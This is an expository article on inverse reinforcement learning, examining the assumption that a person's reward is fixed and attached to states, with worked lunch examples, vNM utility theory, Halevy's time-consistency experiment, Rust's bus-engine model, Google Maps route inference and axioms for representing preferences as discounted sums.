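# Inferring human utility functions with inverse reinforcement learning: the assumption of a fixed, state-based reward

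## Rewards, utilities and the problem of inferring them from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out, from a record of what someone did, what reward they were trying to maximise. The name also refers to the methods for solving this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, which is a number for how good each situation is, and a computer learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but harder for most of what people want, so researchers try to infer it from human behaviour.

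Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s, calling it dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that the two fields developed similar mathematics for different aims. Economists mostly want to predict what people would do under a policy nobody has tried, such as a much lower tax on new cars in Denmark. Machine-learning researchers mostly want to train a machine from human examples. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route preferences in Google Maps. Its builders fitted it to 110 million trips, and it improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent.

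A reward in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a number for a single moment. Economists often use "reward" and "utility" for the same thing, but the best-known theorem about utility, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assigns numbers to outcomes so as to rank gambles over them. An outcome can be a whole course of events. Whether one can derive a person's utility function, in this sense, from the rewards inferred by IRL depends on assumptions that usually go unstated, most of them about time.

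### A model of repeated choice

Most IRL work describes behaviour with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of someone who makes a choice, ends up in a new situation and chooses again. For example, a person might have lunch every day at either a noodle bar (N) or a salad bar (S). Each bar has two exits, a noodle door and a salad door. If the person leaves by the noodle door, they have lunch at the noodle bar the next day, and if they leave by the salad door, they have lunch at the salad bar.

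An MDP has five parts:

- A set of states. Here there are two, N and S.
- A set of actions, here the two doors.
- Transition probabilities, p(s′|s,a): the chance that state s′ comes next when the person takes action a in state s. In the lunch example they are all 0 or 1, since each door always leads to the same bar.
- A reward function. It may depend on the state only, r(s), or on the state and the action, r(s,a). Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, list a further version that also depends on the state that follows.
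- A discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, which is the weight of a reward tomorrow relative to the same reward today.

"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. For example, how the person reached the noodle bar does not affect where each action is likely to take them next.

A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Once the person follows a policy, they produce a history: the full sequence of states and actions. The return of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards:

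r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

Suppose a noodle lunch is worth 1, a salad lunch is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. Eating noodles, then salad, then noodles over three days has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81.

Two further quantities say how good it is to be somewhere and how good it is to do something there. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward. The action value Q(s,a) is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows when the person takes action a. For a person who chooses as well as possible from then on, the two fit together like this:

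Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) among the available actions

The two lines together make up Bellman's equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. V appears on both sides, but when γ is below 1 the equation has exactly one solution, which we can find by repeated substitution. If we start with V equal to 0 everywhere, the first pass gives V(N) = 1 and V(S) = 0, the second gives 1.9 and 0.9, and the third gives 2.71 and 1.71. The values converge to V(N) = 10 and V(S) = 9.

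These values determine which door the person chooses. At the noodle bar, the noodle door has an action value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the salad door has 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. At the salad bar, the action values are 9 and 8.1. The noodle door's value is 0.9 higher at both bars, so the person takes it in both places.

The lead is the same because the reward depends only on the state. Today's lunch is already settled by the time the person reaches the doors, so r(s) appears in the action value of both doors and cancels when they are compared. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture by Oh at Seoul National University, shows the same cancellation in the general case, where an action is best when the expected value of the state it leads to is at least as high as for any other action. The choice an observer sees at the doors therefore depends on the expected value of what follows, and today's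 reward does not affect it.

### The inverse problem

The inverse problem starts with everything in that list except the reward. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, posed it in 1998. By Arora and Doshi's account, he had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then formalised it as the problem of "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". They named two uses, learning a skill from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also gave three algorithms. The first two assume that the observer knows the whole policy. One uses a finite table of rewards, and the other uses a weighted sum of features when there are too many states to list. The third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is closer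 to the data available in practice.

Arora and Doshi's definition of the task is now typical of the field. An observer has an MDP without its reward, and a set of trajectories from a demonstrator (the person being observed), and must find the reward function that best explains the demonstrator's behaviour. Many reward functions usually fit, so the definition depends heavily on what "best" means. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward that is the same everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

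Researchers can also copy a demonstrator's policy directly, which is called imitation learning and doesn't require assuming that the demonstrator is optimising anything. The argument for inferring the reward instead is that it should still apply when circumstances change. Suppose the noodle door is on the left, and a builder swaps what lies behind the two doors. A copied policy of "go left" now leads to salad. An observer who had inferred that noodles are worth more than salad to the person would put the new transition probabilities into Bellman's equation and correctly predict that the person will go right once they know about the swap. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives this as the motivation for the whole field, because knowing the rewards lets one predict behaviour, possibly in a different environment. The argument is good only if the reward stays the same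 when the environment changes, which the observer has to assume.

Optimality is also an assumption, and people don't take the same door every time. In the MDP described so far, the best policy almost always picks a single action in each state, so a person who takes the noodle door on four days out of five looks irrational. Rawat and Rust explain that economists account for this by supposing that the person responds to things the observer can't see (a smell from the kitchen, say), so that a deliberate choice looks random from outside.

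### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern (vNM) has no doors in it, and no rewards or discount factor. It has a set of outcomes and a person who compares gambles over them. If the comparisons obey four axioms, the person ranks gambles as though by the expected value of some utility function. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set the axioms out as follows, here with lunches for outcomes:

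- Completeness. Of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference counts as a judgement. Having no view at all does not.
- Transitivity. If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence. Mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers noodles to salad also prefers a coin toss between noodles and soup to a toss of the same coin between salad and soup, however the coin is weighted.
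- Continuity. If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B for certain.

People have found independence the hardest axiom to accept, and Bowling and colleagues note that it made early readers sceptical of the whole result.

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u with two properties: the person weakly prefers gamble A to gamble B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

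The continuity axiom also shows how to measure u. Suppose a person ranks three plans for the coming week, from best to worst: noodles every day, noodles and salad on alternate days, and salad every day. We set the utility of the noodle week to 1 and that of the salad week to 0. We then offer a choice between the alternating week for certain and a gamble that gives the noodle week with probability p and the salad week with probability 1 − p, and vary p until the person is indifferent. If this break-even point is p = 0.7, the alternating week has a utility of 0.7. With more outcomes, we find each one's break-even gamble between the best and the worst in the same way. Independence then lets us replace every outcome inside a complicated gamble with its break-even gamble, which reduces the whole to a single probability of getting the best outcome rather than the worst. The person prefers whichever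 gamble has the higher probability.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 100 and add 5, the three weeks have utilities of 5, 75 and 105, which rank every gamble just as before. The middle outcome is still seven tenths of the way from worst to best. This is what it means for u to be unique up to scale and shift.

Choices between the two doors could not have produced the figure of 0.7, because each door leads to a known bar and the person never faces a gamble. To get that figure, one would have to add a door whose outcome depends on a coin toss, or make assumptions that take the place of the gamble.

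#### What counts as an outcome

The axioms place no restriction on what the outcomes are. They can be prizes, states such as N and S, or entire histories, as in Bowling and colleagues' version of the theorem. The type of outcome strongly affects what an observer concludes. Suppose the person takes the salad door on Monday and the noodle door on Tuesday. If the outcomes are bars, the person ranked salad above noodles on Monday and noodles above salad on Tuesday, and a single strict ranking cannot contain both. If the outcomes are histories, both choices can fit a single ranking that puts weeks with variety above weeks without it. But almost any sequence of lunches then fits the axioms, because no history occurs twice and so no later choice can contradict an earlier one.

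Anyone who maximises expected return in an MDP satisfies the vNM axioms, with histories as outcomes and the return as the utility function. But a person can satisfy all four axioms and still assign utilities to histories that no sum of momentary rewards reproduces. Bowling and colleagues need a further axiom about time to recover such a sum. A reward function is therefore one rather restrictive way of generating a vNM utility function.

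The table sets the quantities side by side. The last column assumes that the person chooses optimally.

| Quantity | What it is a function of | Does a choice reveal it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| r(s) | The current state | No. It is the same whichever action the person takes, so it cancels |
| r(s,a) | The current state and action | No, unless the future counts for nothing. Otherwise the choice also reflects what comes later |
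| Return | A whole history, given the rewards and the discount factor | Only its order, and only if the person chooses between complete histories |
| Q(s,a) | A state and an action, given the rewards, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and later behaviour | Only its order: the chosen action has the highest Q in that state |
| vNM utility | An outcome, which may be a prize, a state or a history | Choices between gambles reveal it, up to scale and shift |

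### One moment or many

The vNM theorem concerns one preference relation, the ranking that a person has at one moment. It doesn't show that a rational person keeps the same utility function over time, although people sometimes read it that way. Someone who ranks the noodle week highest on Monday and the salad week highest on Thursday can satisfy all four axioms on both days, and the theorem then yields a different utility function for each day. The outcomes being ranked may stretch over years, but the axioms still don't require Thursday's ranking to match Monday's.

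Comparing the two functions to see how much has changed also requires care, because each has its own arbitrary scale and shift. One can ask whether the alternating week is still seven tenths of the way up the scale, but the theorem does not define an absolute sense in which noodles could matter more on Thursday than they did on Monday.

Anyone who pools a person's choices from different dates assumes that the person's reward stayed the same. This assumption is easy to miss in Arora and Doshi's definition of IRL, where the data are many trajectories and the answer is a single reward function, so the same reward has to underlie every trajectory. That may well be reasonable for a helicopter pilot who repeats one manoeuvre in an afternoon, but it is a substantive claim about the person when the data are a year of someone's lunches.

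It is also more than one claim. "Time-invariant" can refer to any of these:

- A time-invariant reward. The function r contains no date, so a noodle lunch has the same reward on day 3 as on day 300.
- Stationary preferences. The person's ranking of two future plans doesn't change when both are postponed equally. If today they would rather have a small treat tomorrow than a larger one the day after, they would also rather have the small treat in eleven days than the larger one in twelve.
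- Stable tastes. The person has the same preferences on every day of observation, with plans described by their distance from the day in question. However they rank lunches one and two days ahead on Monday, they rank lunches one and two days ahead the same way on Thursday.

A person who maximises the same discounted sum of rewards every day, with the same r and the same γ, has all of these properties at once, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse. But a person can have some without the others. Suppose someone's rewards never change, but they give everything after today an extra weight of one half, on top of γ = 0.9. Offered a lunch worth 8 today or one worth 10 tomorrow, they compare 8 with 10 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 4.5 and take the lunch today. If both lunches are moved ten days into the future, the extra half applies to both, so the comparison is between 8 and 9 and the person would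 rather wait. The reward is time-invariant and the person may behave like this every day of their life, yet their preferences are not stationary. Conversely, someone's tastes can change even if their preferences are stationary on each day, as when a person wakes up on Thursday with a new and lasting dislike of noodles but had stationary preferences on Wednesday and has them again on Thursday.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, formally defines the last two properties, though he calls stable tastes "time invariance". He adds time consistency, which means that a person's ranking of two dated payments stays the same as the date of the decision moves. He then proves that any two of these three properties imply the third. For example, suppose that today someone is indifferent between $100 in four weeks and $104 in five. If their tastes are stable, then four weeks from now they will be indifferent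 between $100 four weeks after that and $104 five weeks after that. If their preferences are also stationary, they will still be indifferent when both payments are moved four weeks earlier, to $100 immediately and $104 a week later. These are the same payments they compared at the start, so their ranking has not changed.

Without stable tastes, preferences can have one of the other two properties, stationarity and time consistency, without the other, and this isn't obviously a mistake. Someone may want noodles on Fridays and salad on all other days, and never change their mind. Their preferences are not stationary, because postponing a meal from Friday to Saturday changes which dish they prefer. But they are time consistent, because the person never disagrees with their earlier self. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this point with an example about wine on a particular date, and concludes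 that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* criticizes the same confusion between these properties in research on how groups should choose over time.

Halevy also measured how often people have one of these properties without the others. He gave first-year students at the University of British Columbia lists of choices between a sooner payment and one a week later. At the start of the experiment, students chose between payments now and in one week on the first list, and between payments in four weeks and in five on the second. Four weeks later, they chose again between payments now and in one week on a third list. The later amount at which a student switches to waiting should be the same on the first and second lists if the student's preferences are stationary, on the first and third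 if the student's tastes are stable, and on the second and third if the student is time consistent.

For payments of around $100, 41 of the 117 students passed all three tests. Another 25 had stationary preferences but changed between the two sessions, 12 had stable tastes but not stationary preferences, 15 were time consistent but had neither of the other properties, and 24 failed all three tests. On a strict reading, only 53 students had stable tastes over the four weeks, and an observer would have been wrong to pool the two sessions for the other 64. If differences of a dollar are ignored, pooling would still have been wrong for 50.

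However, these choices are about money, and people can change how they choose between payments without changing what they like. About a third of the 64 always took the immediate payment on at least one of the two lists that offered it. Halevy suggests that many of them may have been short of cash that day. A student who needs money this week but not next may choose differently next week even if their tastes stay the same, and an observer who can't see their bank balance can't tell whether their tastes have changed.

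## Why the reward is assumed to be fixed and attached to states

Researchers assume a fixed reward mostly for practical reasons. A fixed reward keeps the calculations manageable and lets an observer combine evidence from many days. It may also describe a person in a way that still applies when their surroundings change, and earlier researchers used it. None of these reasons is evidence that people's rewards are fixed, and some support only a weaker assumption.

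### Computation

In the lunch example, Bellman's equation had only two unknowns, V(N) and V(S), even though the person goes on having lunch forever. A person at the noodle bar on day 300 faces the same problem as on day 3, with the same doors, the same rewards and the same endless series of lunches ahead. The noodle bar therefore has the same value on both days, and whichever door is best on one day is best on the other, so an optimal policy can ignore the date.

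This requires an infinite horizon as well as a time-invariant reward. Someone who is leaving town on day 300 has no reason to buy a monthly lunch pass on day 299, even if their reward function hasn't changed. If the reward function depends on the date, each bar has a separate value for every day, and with no last day there are infinitely many values to find.

The number of values matters because an observer usually has to solve this forward problem many times. They guess the reward, solve Bellman's equation to find how someone with that reward would behave, compare this with the recorded behaviour, adjust the guess and repeat. Rawat and Rust describe how much computation two ways of solving the equation require. Each pass of repeated substitution takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Cutting the error to a tenth of its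 starting size takes about 22 passes when γ is 0.9, but about 23,000 when γ is 0.9999. Policy iteration, which alternates between valuing a policy and improving it, needs only a few rounds, but the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of states. If we gave each day of a year its own set of states and used this method unchanged, each round would take 365³, or almost 49 million, times as long.

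However, if there is a last day, we can instead start there and work backwards with one pass for each day, which for a year means 365 passes. Handling a reward that depends on the date therefore takes fairly little computation over a fixed period. Economists can also avoid most of the repeated solving. In Hotz and Miller's 1993 method, an observer first estimates the policy by counting how often people take each action in each state. If the reward is a weighted sum of K known features, the observer then solves K + 1 systems of equations, once, at the start. So computation alone is now a fairly weak reason to assume a fixed reward. But the counting works only if people behave the same way each time they return to a state.

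### Evidence from repeated visits

To learn about rewards from such counts, an observer needs a rule that connects how often someone takes an action with how good the action is. The usual one is the soft-max choice rule, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its action value:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ), summing over the available actions a′

The number σ sets how random the person's choices are. When σ is close to 0, the person almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large, they take all actions about equally often. With two actions, the difference between their values is σ times the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the higher-valued one.

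Suppose an observer watches someone leave the noodle bar 100 times, 80 of them by the noodle door. The odds are 4 to 1, so the estimated gap is about 1.39σ, with a standard error of about 0.25σ. If the reward could change every day, the observer would have to estimate 100 gaps from one choice each, which is too little data. Economists therefore use a single set of reward parameters for every person and date, and find the parameters that maximize the product of the probabilities of all the observed choices.

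Pooling the visits risks producing an estimate that doesn't fit the person at any time. If the person took the noodle door on 48 of the first 50 visits but only 32 of the last 50, the gap was about 3.18σ in the first half and 0.58σ in the second, and the pooled estimate of 1.39σ is wrong for both. The observer must hold something constant to learn anything, but it needn't be the whole reward for the whole period. They could assume, for example, that the reward stays the same within each half or that it drifts slowly. The need to hold something constant seems to be the best of the practical reasons for assuming a fixed reward, but it supports a weaker assumption than the one researchers usually make.

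Observers can pool evidence across states too, if they describe states by their features. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that an expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, which a University of Toronto lecture on their method writes as R(s) = w·φ(s). Here φ(s) lists the features of a state and w lists their weights. The return of a history is then

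Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) = w·Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)

The sum on the right is the history's feature count, which is the discounted total of each feature. If "serves noodles" is a feature, the earlier history of noodles, salad and noodles has a noodle count of 1.81, which was also its return because a noodle lunch was worth 1. If a machine's expected feature counts match the expert's, so does its expected return, whatever the weights are. The machine can therefore perform as well as the expert even if nobody finds the right weights. This works only if the weights are the same on every date. If they changed, we couldn't move w outside the sum, and the machine would have to match the expert's features date by date.

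### Transfer to new settings

Ng and Russell argued that a reward describes a task better than a policy does. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to IRL, quotes them as calling the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A lecture at McGill University (2024) presents this claim as an assumption of learning from an expert through IRL. Rawat and Rust quote a milder claim by Ng and Russell, that the reward "often" gives a much more parsimonious description of behaviour.

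How much more compact a reward is than a policy depends on the problem. The lunch example has two rewards and two policy entries, so the reward is no more compact. But in a town with 1,000 road segments and three possible turns at the end of each, the best turn depends on the driver's destination, so a full set of policies has 1,000 × 1,000 × 3 entries, or 3 million. A reward for each turn takes only 3,000 numbers, and only the destination changes from trip to trip. Barnes, Abueg, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, give this as a reason for inferring drivers' rewards instead of copying their routes.

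The portability argument, which Arora and Doshi credit to Russell and the swapped doors illustrated, requires a reward that still applies when the environment changes, but that reward can depend on the date. For the person who wants noodles only on Fridays, a reward that includes the day of the week would transfer to a new town as well as a fixed reward would for anyone else. An observer can also find a reward that fits perfectly in one environment and predicts badly in another. Restricting the reward to states can sometimes help with this, as Fu and colleagues proved in 2018 for a method called adversarial IRL.

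### Precedent

Economists were adding up discounted utilities long before anyone worked on IRL. The standard reference is Paul Samuelson's *A Note on Measurement of Utility* (1937), which also deals with an inverse problem. Samuelson asked what an observer could learn about a person's utility from how they spread their spending of a sum of money over a fixed period. He assumed that the person maximises the discounted sum of the utility they get at each moment.

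Suppose a person with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 divides some money between two years, with no interest, and spends $100 in the first year and $90 in the second. If they have divided it as well as possible, they gain nothing by moving a dollar from one year to the other. Before discounting, an extra dollar must therefore be worth 1/0.9 times as much to them, or about 11 percent more, when they are spending $90 than when they are spending $100. We can infer something about the shape of their utility function from this only because we assumed that the same function applies in both years. If they cared less about spending in the second year, they might have divided the money in the same way.

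Samuelson called it completely arbitrary to assume that people maximise a sum of this form, and he denied that utility in this sense had any connection with welfare. Economists adopted the formula anyway, and in 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived it from axioms about preferences.

Engineers came to a similar model by another route. Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard developed the MDP around 1960, and Barnes and colleagues trace the inverse problem to Rudolf Kálmán, who posed it for control systems in 1964. Machine-learning researchers later adopted the framework. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the "reward hypothesis", the idea that we can think of all goals as the maximisation of a reward signal, among the field's three dogmas. They accept that all three helped the field to develop, but want researchers to reconsider whether they belong in its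 foundations. Following precedent lets researchers reuse each other's solution methods and compare their results, but it gives us almost no reason to believe that a particular person has a fixed reward.

### A plausible case: bus engines

Sometimes the assumption is reasonable. John Rust, who co-wrote the survey, published *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* in 1987. It is about Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher had to decide whether to keep or replace each bus's engine.

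The state in Rust's model is the mileage since the last replacement, x, in 90 bands of 5,000 miles. The rewards are costs with a minus sign:

r(x, keep) = −c(x)

r(x, replace) = −RC − c(0)

Here c(x) is the cost of running an engine for a month at mileage x, and RC is the cost of replacing it. The mileage goes up by a random amount if Zurcher keeps the engine and resets to zero if he replaces it. A replacement is expensive now but makes the bus cheaper to run for years, so the choice depends on future costs as well as present ones.

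Zurcher also knew things that were not in the data, such as whether an engine was making a strange noise. Rust represented these by adding a random term to the reward for each action. If the terms follow the type 1 extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, and are independent from month to month given the mileage, Zurcher's choices follow the soft-max rule exactly. Rawat and Rust describe both assumptions as restrictive and justify them by the computation they save. Independence is especially hard to believe for engines, because it means that a strange noise in March does not make one in April any more likely.

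Rust used about ten years of monthly records for 104 buses. He set γ at 0.9999 per month and, in the simplest version, assumed that running costs rise in proportion to mileage. Pooling all the buses, he estimated RC at about 9.76 and the rise in monthly running cost at about 0.0026 for each 5,000 miles. Both are in units of σ, so only their ratio means much. At 200,000 miles, an engine costs about 0.105 a month more to run than a new one. Replacing it costs about 93 times that monthly difference, so it can be sensible to run an engine for a very long time.

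A time-invariant reward is plausible here because engines wear out in much the same way from year to year, a bus company has a steady interest in low costs, and mileage captures a good deal of what matters about an engine's past. Researchers can also compare the estimated replacement cost with the company's invoices, while no such record exists for how much a person enjoyed a meal. Still, the model assumes that the cost of a new engine relative to running an old one stayed the same throughout the ten years, and that Zurcher didn't become more cautious after a bad breakdown. Rust also tested whether all 104 buses could share one set of parameters, and he clearly rejected the hypothesis, although part of the difference was in how far the buses drove each month, which affects the transition probabilities and not the reward.

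### Which methods use which reward

Rust's reward depends on the action as well as the state, because the company pays for a new engine only when Zurcher replaces one. Ng and Russell's reward depends only on the state, as does the reward in Oh's derivation, and the McGill University lecture defines a reward as the desirability of being in a state. The state-only reward is a convention rather than part of the definition of IRL, and many of the main methods also work with state-action rewards.

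*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines prior knowledge about the reward with evidence from the expert's actions. This produces a probability distribution over reward functions, which shows how uncertain an observer should be. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described maximum causal entropy IRL as the most popular formulation at the time. Among policies whose expected feature counts match the expert's, this method selects the most random one, to assume as little as possible beyond the data. The result is the same soft-max formula that Rust derived from unobserved influences on Zurcher, which is the main reason Rawat and Rust treat the two literatures as closely related.

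| Method | How an observer chooses among rewards | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell | The expert's policy should beat the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible | State |
| Abbeel and Ng | The machine's feature counts should match the expert's | State, through its features |
| Bayesian (Ramachandran and Amir) | Prior knowledge combined with the likelihood of the expert's actions | Either, depending on the prior |
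| Maximum causal entropy | The most random policy that matches the expert's feature counts | State and action, through features |
| Dynamic discrete choice | The parameters that make the observed choices most probable | State and action, plus an unobserved term |

In their standard forms, all five methods use the same reward function at every date. They differ more in whether the reward depends on the state alone or also on the action, a choice that matters most when actions have costs of their own. Rawat and Rust say that economic applications rarely fit state-only rewards, because people's payoffs usually depend on what they do. For example, a reader who pays for each episode of a serial incurs that cost by choosing to read on.

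### Route preferences in Google Maps

The study by Barnes and colleagues shows how useful a fixed reward can be for predicting behaviour. The states are about 200 million road segments, and the reward is attached to the transition from one segment to the next. The rewards are zero or negative, there is no discounting, and the trip ends at the destination, so the best route is the one with the smallest total penalty. This penalty covers everything drivers seem to dislike, not only time.

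The data came from two weeks of trips by people navigating with the app. The researchers compared several reward models, the smallest with 3,900 parameters. The largest part of the final model had 360 million, roughly one for each permitted move between segments. The baseline was the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The inferred reward raised the share of driving routes that exactly matched the one the driver took from about 43 percent to just under 50 percent worldwide. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested in nine cities, the share rose from about 45 to 56 percent.

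A fixed reward also makes the system fast to use. Once the researchers have a number for every move, they can store the numbers in a database and answer each request with an ordinary route-finding algorithm. If the reward depended on the hour or the driver, they would have to store many more numbers or calculate them on request.

But this also means the model leaves out a lot of what drivers may care about. It uses static estimates of travel time based on past traffic, so it can't represent someone who avoids a road by a school at 8:30 but is happy to use it at 10. Drivers in the same region also share one reward, even if one hates motorways and another hates traffic lights. A reward fitted in one region predicted less well in others, which suggests that preferences vary at least by place.

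The reward for a turn also doesn't depend on earlier turns, so a driver's fifth awkward left turn gets the same penalty as the first. The researchers removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long. This is a sensible way to filter out bad data, but it may also remove people who were driving for pleasure, whose trips are probably the hardest to explain as the best route to a destination.

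Finally, some of the inferred numbers reflect something other than drivers' preferences. On one road in Nottingham, the map wrongly treated a gated stretch as private property, although the gate is never closed. Drivers went through it, and the model accounted for this by giving that stretch a large positive adjustment. The adjustment improved the suggested routes by correcting a mistake in the map. A similar adjustment in Syracuse, New York, is for a road that is closed only occasionally. A driver there might always want the quickest way through but take different routes on different days. The model has just one number for the road, whether it is open or closed.

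## Checking whether a sum of fixed rewards can represent a person's preferences

An observer could account for the road in Syracuse by recording whether it is open. But even if the observer records everything, a vNM utility over whole histories can't always be written as a sum of rewards for each step. Several researchers have worked out which further conditions allow it to be written as a discounted sum, and an observer can test most of them before fitting a reward.

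### From one number per history to one number per step

If a reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, any vNM utility can be written as a sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the amount it adds to the utility of the history. Suppose a person receives either $0 or $100 each day, and their utility for a history is the square root of their total pay. The first $100 gives a reward of 10, the second 4.14 and the third 3.18. These rewards sum to the right utility, but an observer would have to learn a separate reward for every possible past, and after 30 days there are more than a billion possible pasts.

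IRL usually avoids this by assuming a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. In 1960, Koopmans gave the first set of conditions for something similar, for endless streams of consumption with no uncertainty. His best-known condition is stationarity. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) describes it as the requirement that if two streams start the same way, changing their shared beginning should not affect which one the person prefers. If someone prefers noodles and then salad to salad and then noodles after a day of soup, they must have the same preference after a day of curry.

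A discounted sum also requires some independence between periods. How willing someone is to give up noodles today for noodles tomorrow can't depend on what they will eat the day after. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) notes that Koopmans made this kind of assumption in later work, and that most such arguments cover only outcomes that are certain.

Testing only guaranteed streams of pay leaves a serious gap for anyone who wants a vNM utility function. The person whose utility is the square root of total pay ranks guaranteed streams by their total, exactly as if their reward were the number of dollars received each day, with no discounting. If two streams share the same first day, changing that day in both never changes the person's ranking. This person passes every test that uses guaranteed streams, and only a choice involving a gamble can show that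 their utility is not a sum.

### Ignoring the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh therefore start from the vNM axioms for gambles over histories and add conditions about time. The weakest is memorylessness: a person who has arrived in some state ranks gambles over what happens next in the same way, however they got there. If t is a single step and h is the history that follows it, the utility then has this form:

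u(t, then h) = r(t) + m(t) u(h)

The proof starts from memorylessness, which means that putting t in front of every possible future doesn't change how the person ranks gambles over those futures. A vNM utility is unique up to a positive scale factor and a shift, so the utilities with t in front must be a scaled and shifted version of the utilities without it. The shift is the reward r(t), and the scale factor is the multiplier m(t).

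With the multiplier, a sum can represent preferences that an ordinary sum cannot. Suppose a large lunch has a reward of 5 and multiplies the reward of dinner by 0.1, because it spoils the person's appetite, and a light lunch has a reward of 3 and a multiplier of 1. A good dinner is worth 10 and a plain one 8. The person prefers the large lunch if there is no dinner, and prefers the good dinner after either lunch. But they prefer the light lunch followed by the plain dinner, worth 3 + 8 = 11, to the large lunch followed by the good dinner, worth 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.

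Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh remove the multiplier by strengthening memorylessness to a condition they call additivity. It applies to two gambles that have the same opening with the same probability but continue differently after it. The gambles may also differ in what happens if that opening does not occur. Replacing the opening in both gambles with another that ends in the same state must not change which gamble is better. The multiplier is then 1 at every step, and the utility is a plain sum of rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh treat ordinary discounting as a chance that the process ends at each step.

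Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider people who care only about where they end up. In chess or tennis, it doesn't matter how a player wins, but in gymnastics and diving the whole performance counts. If only the start and end states matter, the utility of a history is φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ of states. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn IRL users that a reward function may not adequately capture a person's preferences unless those preferences are known to satisfy both additivity and the vNM axioms.

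### When the discount has to vary

Bowling and colleagues use one further axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It means that, for any futures A and B, if a person prefers A to B by some amount, they prefer "step t, then A" to "step t, then B" by γ(t) times that amount. The axiom states this using gambles because the vNM axioms start from rankings, not amounts. For example, when γ(t) is 1 and a coin toss decides between two futures, the person must be indifferent about which of the two comes after step t, even if they like one far more than the other.

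A person's preferences satisfy this axiom and the four vNM axioms if and only if

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

with every γ(t) between 0 and 1. If we allow γ(t) to be any non-negative number, the axiom becomes equivalent to memorylessness. The usual model in IRL needs something stronger, because it uses the same γ for every step. The discount has to vary whenever what a person has just done changes how much they care about the rest of the history, as the large lunch did.

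Pitis illustrates this with someone walking along a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, and the walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The walker's utilities are:

- 100 for staying on the low path, 0 for staying on the middle path and 50 for staying on the high path.
- 80 for jumping down from the middle path at once, and 70 for doing so after one step.
- 70 for going from the high path to the low one as fast as possible, and 60 for waiting one step before starting down.

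Suppose we try to fit a fixed reward with γ = 0.9. A step along the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and a step along the high path 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Staying on the middle path forever is then worth −20, and staying on the high path forever −30. But the walker prefers the high path, by 50 to 0. Pitis shows that every constant discount below 1 reverses the order. A varying discount solves the problem. If a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, then waiting there for one step is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 and staying forever is worth 25 + 0.5 × 50 = 50, as required.

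Pitis derives the varying discount from seven axioms. He applies them to a starting state together with a policy, rather than to a history, because a history leaves out the dangers that a person risked but avoided. Four are versions of the vNM axioms. The other three are that the person is indifferent between policies that lead to identical behaviour, that they rank plans the same way just before and just after taking an action, and that events matter less the more distant they are. He also assumes that preferences don't depend on the past. The discount can be above 1 for some steps, as long as the future is discounted in the long run. For example, the discount on the high path could be 1.2 if the walker had an even chance of tripping and sliding down at each step, because the chance of still being on the path would halve with each step, which would keep the expected utility finite.

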